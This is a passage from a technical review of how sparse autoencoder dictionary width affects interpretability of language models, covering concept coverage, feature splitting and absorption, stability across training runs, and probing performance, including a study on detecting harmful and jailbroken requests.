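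This problem occurs in practice with end-to-end training. In Karvonen's experiments, fully end-to-end dictionaries had about the same added loss as those with a brief KL stage, but scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests, including tests of feature absorption and of whether changing a latent affects only the intended property. Karvonen cautions that the end-to-end dictionaries may still be more faithful to the model's computation, which could be harder to interpret than is assumed in these tests. Lee and Heimersheim found no sign of this greater faithfulness in GPT-2, where moving an activation along an end-to-end latent's direction changed the output no more than moving it along an ordinary latent's.

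Gao and colleagues tried to measure behaviour and readability together. They described each latent in a GPT-2 small dictionary by short token patterns, simulated its activations from those descriptions alone, and spliced the decoded result into the model. The spliced model's predictions were better than those of a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. They improved with wider dictionaries and with fewer active latents, whereas more active latents help when the actual activations are used. The patterns were too simple to describe complex latents, so the test probably underestimates how much behaviour a good explanation could preserve.

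## What do the extra latents represent?

Some latents in a wider dictionary respond to concepts that a narrower one missed. Others respond to finer cases of concepts that the narrower one already covered, and sometimes a more general latent then stops activating on those cases. All three changes can lower the reconstruction error, so a falling error curve doesn't show which of them is happening.

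### Rarer concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested concept coverage in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman" just barely counted, but one that mentioned "mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman" didn't.

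The team then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared whether each concept had its own latent with how often its name appeared in text resembling the dictionaries' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. That frequency was a little under one mention per million tokens for the narrowest dictionary and near one per 12 million for the widest, which had only about 12 million live latents.

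By this rule, a dictionary needs roughly a billion live latents before it is likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many live latents as Anthropic's widest dictionary has. If the share of live latents stayed at 35%, the total width would be nearly 3 billion. If the training data also grew 85-fold, so that each latent still got as many examples, training compute would rise about 7,000-fold.

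Changing the training text may take less compute than widening the dictionary. If the same concept occurs once per million tokens in some specialised collection, then by the same rule a dictionary trained on that collection would need only about a million live latents. This assumes that the required width depends on the concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text, not in the model's. Anthropic's data can't confirm this, because the dictionaries' text closely resembled the text used to train Sonnet.

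The rule fits the simplest version of the allocation model described earlier, in which N latents go to the N most common concepts. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is roughly proportional to 1/i (Zipf's law), the frequency of the rarest concept with its own latent is proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues suggest this connection but call it speculative.

Even the widest dictionary was far from complete. When asked, Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. That combination may be good enough for reconstruction, but someone searching for a New York City latent would not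 find one.

An outside reader of Anthropic's results made a rougher check of whether wide dictionaries retain the concepts in narrow ones. Of 22 safety-relevant latents Anthropic listed from its 1-million-latent dictionary, 7 had a related counterpart in its list from the 34-million-latent one. This is weak evidence that the larger dictionary lacks the other 15, because Anthropic listed only examples of what it found. The check does show that concepts are hard to follow between dictionaries using published examples alone.

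### New information or finer detail?

Anthropic's dictionaries also contain clear cases of feature splitting. The 1-million-latent dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven, each for something more specific. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes nearby, while none of the nearest latents in the narrowest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. The extra width therefore brought both subdivisions and new concepts, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate the proportion of each.

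In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed stitching, a method for separating the two. They trained eight ReLU dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and moved latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones.

Leask and colleagues began by adding one latent from the wider dictionary to the narrower one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rose, the combined dictionary was representing something twice, and they call the added latent a reconstruction latent.

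Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted the wider dictionary's latents by their similarity to the narrower dictionary's. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the narrower dictionary were classed as novel. Adding these to the narrower dictionary tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while adding closer matches tended to increase it. The researchers therefore added all the novel latents, which raised the number of active latents per token. They then linked the remaining latents to similar ones in the narrower dictionary, forming groups, and replaced the narrower dictionary's members of each group with the wider one's. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, and completing them turned the narrower dictionary into the wider one.

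When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the wider dictionary were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the narrower dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The other 879 represented much the same information as the original 768, so most of the net increase seems to represent new information. Adding only the novel latents reduced the squared error by almost 10%, compared with 18% for the whole step. Finer versions of existing latents therefore contributed nearly half of the improvement.

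The count of novel latents may be too high. A direction that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold. One that combines three has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so the shortcut would classify it as novel even if the narrower dictionary already contained all three. A pair of Gemma Scope dictionaries also required a lower threshold of 0.4, which makes the proportions hard to compare between models.

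Such combinations do occur, as some latents in the wider dictionaries resembled several latents in the narrower ones, which ordinary splitting wouldn't produce. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A wider one can use nine, one for each combination, and needs only one. Sparsity favours the wider dictionary, although it has no latent for "blue" or "square". With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the first approach would take 40 latents and the second 400, so combinations of common properties could use up a lot of width.

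Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and represented each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 as a combination of about four of them. It split an Albert Einstein latent into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

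The parts the meta-SAE found closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents, so many latents in a wide dictionary look like mixtures of those in a narrow one. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise or detail specific to each latent, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

These results weaken the case that a wide enough dictionary will list a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their narrow dictionaries were incomplete, and many latents in their wide ones could be broken down. They conclude that no single width is right for every purpose and recommend trying several for each task. The stitching experiments covered only two small models and no dictionaries with millions of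 latents, but the splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests the problem persists at that scale.

### Absorption

Splitting is fairly harmless if the general latent remains or its replacements are easy to find. Absorption is worse because the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some inputs where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified the problem using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known.

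Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction p and the word "short" as a direction q. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. Since "short" always starts with S, its activation contains p + q. Two dictionaries can both reproduce this exactly:

| Dictionary | Latents active on "short" | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | p at 1, q at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbing | (p + q)/√2 at √2 | 1 | 1.41 |

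In the absorbing dictionary, the latent for "short" also supplies the "starts with S" direction, so the general "starts with S" latent can stay off for that word. The general latent still activates on "sand" and "silver", but it now represents "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

An L1 penalty directly favors absorption. A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to represent something else in the activation, which lowers the reconstruction error. Some of the improvement in a scaling curve could therefore come from latents that have become less reliable.

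Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature did not activate when the specific one was present. The other two latents were unaffected.

They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly,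 so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter.

To check that the model used this information, the researchers asked it to name the first letter of "short" while they switched off individual latents. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer, but it had little effect once they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

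### How absorption changes with width

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues first find the latents that together best detect a letter. They begin with one and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that a clean split, such as one dictionary's separate latents for upper- and lower-case L, doesn't count as absorption. They then look for words that a probe on the original activations classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. A word counts as absorbed if one other latent, whose direction contains some of the letter direction, affects the model's answer much more than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

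This method probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent activates only weakly. It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the letter information to later tokens. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced the switching-off step with a measurement of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, which works at any layer.

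Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher with 65,536 latents than with 16,384, and higher when fewer latents were active. The effect of width makes sense because wider dictionaries have more latents for specific words, such as "short", and these can absorb the feature for the word's first letter.

Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent.

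Sparsity may affect absorption even more than width does. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured absorption rates of 22% to 32% in TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents with 20 to 40 active. With 160 or more active, no TopK dictionary exceeded 2.4% at any tested width. ReLU dictionaries reached at most 7.8%, but in the sparsest of them, the main letter latents activated on as few as 9% of the relevant words, and no other latent covered the words they missed. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that a dictionary never learned the general feature.

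Matryoshka training addresses the cause, because its first group of latents must reconstruct the activation alone. If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one, leaving the general latent off would increase the first group's error. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B with an average of 40 active:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
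|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries had more reliable general latents despite their higher reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues trained them with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and nearly all of their downstream metrics improved or held steady as width increased, while those of other designs often got worse. The harm from greater width therefore comes partly from the training objective. Using five nested groups increased training time by about 50%.

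First letters are a convenient but unusual test, because almost every word belongs to some first-letter category. Absorption rates for more abstract properties, such as deception, could be quite different. They are much harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the cases in which a latent for such a property should activate.

### Would another training run find the same latents?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries from two runs that differ only in their random starting weights become less similar as they widen. If wider dictionaries were converging on a model's true features, their similarity should increase.

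Researchers trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents met this standard. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

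Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionaries and kept everything else equal. It also fell when they allowed more latents to be active, and rose when they trained longer. They trained all widths on the same number of tokens, but wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge, so some of the drop in overlap at large widths may be due to incomplete training.

Other studies report very different levels of agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 small, and Leask and colleagues compared pairs of their ReLU dictionaries of equal width.

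| Study | Subject model | Width | Latents found again in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Several | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 16,384 | About 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The table exaggerates the effect of width. The studies used different subject models, the first two compared only decoder directions, and Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries agree more than TopK ones even at similar sparsity. Their controlled comparison on Pythia is better evidence that width reduces agreement. Gemma Scope can't be used to test this, because Google DeepMind used the same random seed for the whole collection.

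The number of active latents, k, may have a larger effect than any of these differences. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none were stable at k = 256. But raising k is also one of the most effective ways to lower reconstruction error, and it reduces absorption, so k shouldn't be chosen by any one of these measures alone.

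Some of the disagreement is less serious than it looks. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each latent reappeared across their 96 runs, and found that most reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable latents activated on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency.

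The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but as a group they occupied a similar low-dimensional region of the activation space each time, so they were not simply noise either. Each dictionary seems to divide this region differently, which would explain why reconstruction error can be consistent between runs even when many of the latents are not.

Wider dictionaries devote more latents to rare concepts, and rare latents are less stable, so we should expect some loss of agreement between runs as width grows. The loss still matters to anyone who wants a complete catalogue of what a model represents. Paulo and Belrose found latents with good explanations that appeared in one run but not in another, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that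 Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee agreement between runs.

Combining several training runs may produce a more repeatable set of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and used the most stable ones to initialise a new dictionary of 16,384 latents. On GPT-2 small, after brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had competitive scores on SAEBench.

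### Are the latents easier to explain?

Splitting would explain why OpenAI's short token patterns captured latents better in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. A short pattern can capture a latent for one word more easily than a latent for a broad topic. But a dictionary could score well on this test with thousands of latents for single words and no reliable latent for anything general.

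Scores from language models have a similar weakness. Bussmann and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini explain and score 1,000 latents from each of their dictionaries. The Matryoshka latents scored about the same as the BatchTopK ones, although the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The test is apparently poor at detecting the gaps that absorption leaves, because an explanation such as "words starting with S" gives correct predictions on nearly every passage unless the sample includes an absorbed word.

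Stable latents tend to be easier to explain. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations of the latents in two 32,768-latent dictionaries. The average score was 0.72, and latents that appeared in more runs scored higher. Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among stable latents as among unstable ones. If wider dictionaries contain a larger share of unstable latents, their average score could fall even while the number of well-explained latents rises.

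A good score is also weak evidence that an explanation holds for inputs unlike those used to write it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one to the other, so the alphabet can change while the words stay the same. Karne used dictionaries of 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope 2 on Gemma 3 27B. The test used latents that activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatic labels described a topic or meaning, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders".

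At layer 53, these latents missed 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the same sentences in Serbian Latin and 35% in Serbian Cyrillic. The labels did not indicate these differences. Some of the misses were due to incomplete labels. In a manual check of 60 misses, 92% of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept. In the other cases, the latent was evidently responding to something its label left out.

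Karne also repeated part of the study with dictionaries 16 times as wide (262,144 latents), measuring how much the sets of active latents overlapped when the alphabet, language, wording or meaning changed. The overlap was lower throughout, but its pattern across layers was nearly identical. He attributes the drop to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. Splitting could also contribute, if separate latents replaced one that covered several languages. The comparison did not include how often labelled latents missed sentences, so it is unknown whether labels from wider dictionaries generalise better or worse.

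Finally, a plausible explanation of a latent doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the subject model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a control experiment in which Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible automatic explanations. A random network's activations still depend on the tokens it receives, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words. Word-specific latents are also common in wide dictionaries. A fair test of whether added width makes latents more interpretable would therefore compare each dictionary with one of the same width trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model, and count only the difference in interpretability scores.

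## Do wider dictionaries make better probes?

Researchers can probe with a dictionary in two ways, and extra width could help with one but not the other. They can look for a single latent that already matches a known concept, such as positive sentiment, or they can train a classifier on several latents and check whether it beats one trained on the raw activations. The second test is harder to pass because the encoder computes the latents from the activations, so it can make information easier to use but can't add any.

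### One latent for one concept

Gao and colleagues ran the first test on 61 yes-or-no tasks, covering topics such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews, people's occupations and whether a text is encoded in base64. For each task, they fitted a separate probe to every latent in the dictionary. Each probe has only two constants, w and b, and gives the answer "yes" the probability

q = 1/(1 + e^−(wz + b))

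where z is the latent's value before TopK sets most latents to zero. The score for the task is the lowest cross-entropy that any latent achieves, so lower is better.

On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally scored better. Scores also improved as the number of active latents (k) increased, but got worse at k = 512, where the scaling law also breaks down.

Gao and colleagues tracked probe scores during training for GPT-4 dictionaries of about 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents. The scores improved during training, although the dictionaries never saw any labels, and beat the baseline of 0.600 obtained by probing single entries of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues plotted the scores but didn't tabulate them, so they gave no exact figure for the benefit of width. The widest dictionary was at a disadvantage because latents that matched the tasks began to develop only after about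 10 billion training tokens, and its training stopped before it converged.

The baseline, which uses single entries of the residual stream, is easy to beat. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. A cross-entropy of 0.600 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Single entries are poor detectors, as we would expect if the model stores its features in superposition.

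Wider dictionaries also give probes more latents to choose from, so some of the improvement could be luck. Suppose a task has 1,000 examples, every latent is meaningless, and the researchers fit and score the probes on the same examples. The best of 131,072 latents would beat guessing by about 0.010 nats, and the best of 16.8 million by about 0.015. This effect is too small to matter much unless the datasets are tiny.

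*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) directly controlled for the number of candidates when counting close matches between single features and the categories of an ontology. At the strictest threshold, 491,520 SAE features produced 479 matches, while 491,520 random vectors produced 6. The original encoder's 61,440 features produced none.

These results support the claim that trained dictionaries contain latents for many concepts people would look for. However, Gao and colleagues call their metric quite noisy and note that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

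### Classifiers on several latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough version of the second test. They collected 113 datasets, each labelled for a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence is grammatical. They took the activation at the last token of each text from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes worked best, and passed it through Gemma Scope dictionaries.

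Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on a few selected latents, like the sparse probes described earlier. The probes used 16 latents for ease of interpretation and 128 for accuracy. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, and at each width the study used the dictionary with the most active latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues used five methods trained on the raw activations as baselines: logistic regression, the same regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

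The researchers compared the test results of two imagined practitioners, one who could choose SAE probes and one who could not. Each picked whichever available method did best on validation data, then used it on unseen test data. Counting the datasets on which some SAE probe came out ahead would have been misleading, because with enough SAEs to choose from, one will often win by chance.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might protect against overfitting:

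| Condition | What they varied | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test examples in another language or altered in other ways | Often worse than logistic regression |

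The practitioner picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in some of these conditions, so the method gave them a chance. With very little data, many of these choices were ties between methods with perfect validation scores, which the researchers broke in favour of the SAE.

A nearly perfect latent can fail under distribution shift. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one latent from a dictionary of 131,000 had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase. Removing latents that a language model classified as irrelevant helped on two of three distribution-shift tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the loss from the shift was much larger, mainly because the relevant latents did not generalise.

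The researchers tested a single dictionary of about 128,000 latents on Llama-3.1 8B and again found no average advantage. They also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B at a width of 16,000. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Sparsity matters more than width

Kantamneni and colleagues chose their dictionaries after comparing all the Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20. Averaged over datasets, sparsities and numbers of latents in the probe, narrower dictionaries did slightly better, but performance barely changed with width. At a given width, probes did better with dictionaries that had more active latents, and with classifiers that used more latents.

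Two later studies fit this pattern. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained spam detectors on Gemma 2 9B. A dictionary of about 262,000 latents with 259 active did worse than one of 16,384 with 408 active. The two dictionaries differ in both width and sparsity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) varied sparsity at two widths, about 16,000 and 32,000 latents. On the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, the paper's new design worked best with 320 active latents at both widths, far more than the 32 used in many scaling experiments.

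More active latents also reduce reconstruction error, as does greater width. In the Gemma Scope comparison, a much wider dictionary did not improve probes, though it should have if better reconstruction were what improved them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the downstream tasks people care about.

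The finding that probe performance stays flat as dictionaries widen has two weaknesses. Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries were probably undertrained, which would hide some of the benefit of width. Many of the 113 tasks also concern common subjects, such as sentiment, US states and well-known occupations, which a narrow dictionary may already cover.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

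In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They trained probes to detect these requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. They expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to ignore superficial patterns and so work better on new kinds of prompts.

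They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks not in the training set. Some harmless test prompts contained harmful text, for example by asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. No single latent fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on familiar prompts, but they did clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

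The original dictionaries had been trained on ordinary text and might have lacked latents for chat, so the team trained them further on conversations. This closed about half of the gap to the linear probe and helped most in dictionaries with few active latents. Retraining from scratch on conversations worked about as well. The post plots results for dictionaries of several sparsities but includes no conclusion about width.

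Part of the problem was the reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the SAE's output instead of the original activation had an AUC 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. With dictionaries trained further on conversations, the drop on new prompts was 0.039. A reconstruction with a small average error can therefore lack information that matters only when the prompts change.

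Squared error weights every direction equally, so it barely rises when a dictionary loses a low-variance property that a probe needs. If a property accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out entirely raises the normalized reconstruction error by only 0.001, even if a probe depends on that property alone.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. Or its latents may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the real ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true. A better or wider dictionary might fix only some of these problems.

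The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing negative results from other groups as well as its own. It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, though it did not call them useless, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in them. It advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding why SAEs fail at downstream tasks. Google DeepMind nevertheless released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year.

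### Is probing the wrong test?

One reader of the post objected that the comparison favours linear probes, because they are trained on labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE is trained without labels. The model might also represent harm slightly differently from how the researchers define it, in which case a latent could match the model's representation perfectly and still score badly. The reader proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

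The gap also appears in artificial data, where researchers test for the exact features that generated the data, so a mismatch between people's concepts and the model's can't explain all of it. *SynthSAEBench* reports an average F1 score of 0.974 for supervised probes trained to detect the 4,096 most common features, and about 0.88 for the best SAE design. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also used artificial data, found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

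Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger defence of SAEs in *Position*. They argue that the negative results concern concepts a researcher can name in advance, while SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a news headline. A probe can test whether headlines about protests get more clicks, but only if someone first proposes protests. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, which the researcher can rank by how well they predict clicks.

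*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the size of the error in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925. The model therefore had the information, but no single SAE latent passed the study's tests for that property.

The same strength helps researchers find flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They removed this and other accidental clues before training any probes, so SAEs had improved the data used to train the winning linear probe.

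Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in the dictionary of 1 million latents that seemed to detect bad grammar. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, it often activated on sentences labelled as correct, such as "He will can go". Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. Where the two differed, this single latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents or one on raw activations, both trained on the faulty labels.

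The same discoveries could be made without SAEs. An ordinary logistic regression also flagged mislabelled CoLA sentences. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent that responded mostly to punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They got the same clue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. Latents are still useful in practice because many already have published descriptions, and they can separate clues that an ordinary probe combines into one score.

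Neither defence of SAEs establishes how wide a dictionary should be. A wider one contains more candidate concepts, but the researcher has more to sort through, and more of them will seem to predict the outcome by chance.

### Positive results

Some studies have found that SAE probes perform better than ordinary ones. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a small advantage on a dataset about biological weapons. Their SAE probe used each latent's highest value in the prompt, so it could pick up information spread over many tokens.

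Kantamneni and colleagues used 60 of their datasets to test SAE probes that could read the whole prompt. These probes beat an ordinary probe on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes read only the last token. But the ordinary probe read only the last token in both comparisons. When the researchers added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, and let each side choose between reading one token and reading them all, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

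Other positive results are harder to explain this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues find that the studies differ in the latents, classifier and baseline they use, as well as in how they combine tokens, so no single choice accounts for the disagreement. One study with a positive result converted latents to on-off values before training a classifier, but when Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their probes got worse.

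The most practical positive result comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. It describes probes that detect personal information in messages handled by an online retailer's AI agents. The probes were trained on synthetic examples and had to work on real ones. SAE probes generalised much better than other probes, and matched language models used as judges at far lower cost. SAEs failed on this kind of distribution shift in the two studies above, so the outcome seems to depend on the task. SAE probes may work better for names and addresses than for harmful intent, which is less concrete.

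In the vision study, classifiers trained on SAE features also generalised better to unfamiliar images than those trained on the original embeddings, except for one model, a ResNet. On text, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports the same average score over eight datasets, 92.21, for probes on SAE latents and probes on raw activations. A slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each example scored 92.38, but that lead is about the size of the uncertainty in the scores, and the paper attaches a corrigendum to this comparison.

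### Why width can pull both ways

A wider dictionary can provide better probes for rare concepts but worse ones for broad concepts. A concept too rare to have a latent in a narrow dictionary can gain one in a wider dictionary, while a broad concept's latent may split into several narrower ones or, through absorption, fail to fire on some examples of the concept.

Suppose the latents for a concept never activate on "no" examples. If the chosen latents activate on a share r of the "yes" examples, the AUC is 0.5 + r/2, because the probe ranks those examples correctly and the rest no better than chance. The table shows one concept in four hypothetical dictionaries.

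| How the dictionary represents the concept | AUC, best latent | AUC, 16 latents | AUC, 128 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latent for it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One general latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A general latent, with a tenth of cases absorbed by 20 specific latents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 specific latents, each covering 1% of cases | 0.505 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The change from the first row to the second shows the benefit of width, and the lower rows show its drawbacks. Probes on many latents can make up for splitting and absorption, which may be one reason Kantamneni and colleagues got better results with more latents. A study's choice of probe size can therefore determine whether extra width seems to help.

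Having many latents doesn't help when labelled examples are scarce. With only ten "yes" examples, a probe in the last row can learn about at most ten of the 100 specific latents, so its AUC can't exceed 0.55. A probe on raw activations avoids this problem if the specific latents share a direction, like the "starts with S" direction in the latent for "short". This may explain why SAEs didn't have the advantage on scarce data that the researchers had hoped for.

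A wider dictionary may be the only thing that helps a single-latent probe detect a rare concept. By Anthropic's rule for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept mentioned once in 5 million tokens would probably have its own latent in the dictionary with 12 million live latents, but probably not in the one with about a million. Such a gain would barely change an average over 113 mostly common concepts, and small losses on broad concepts could cancel it. Sorting the tasks by how often each concept appears in the dictionary's training text would separate the two effects.

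## Do wider dictionaries steer better?

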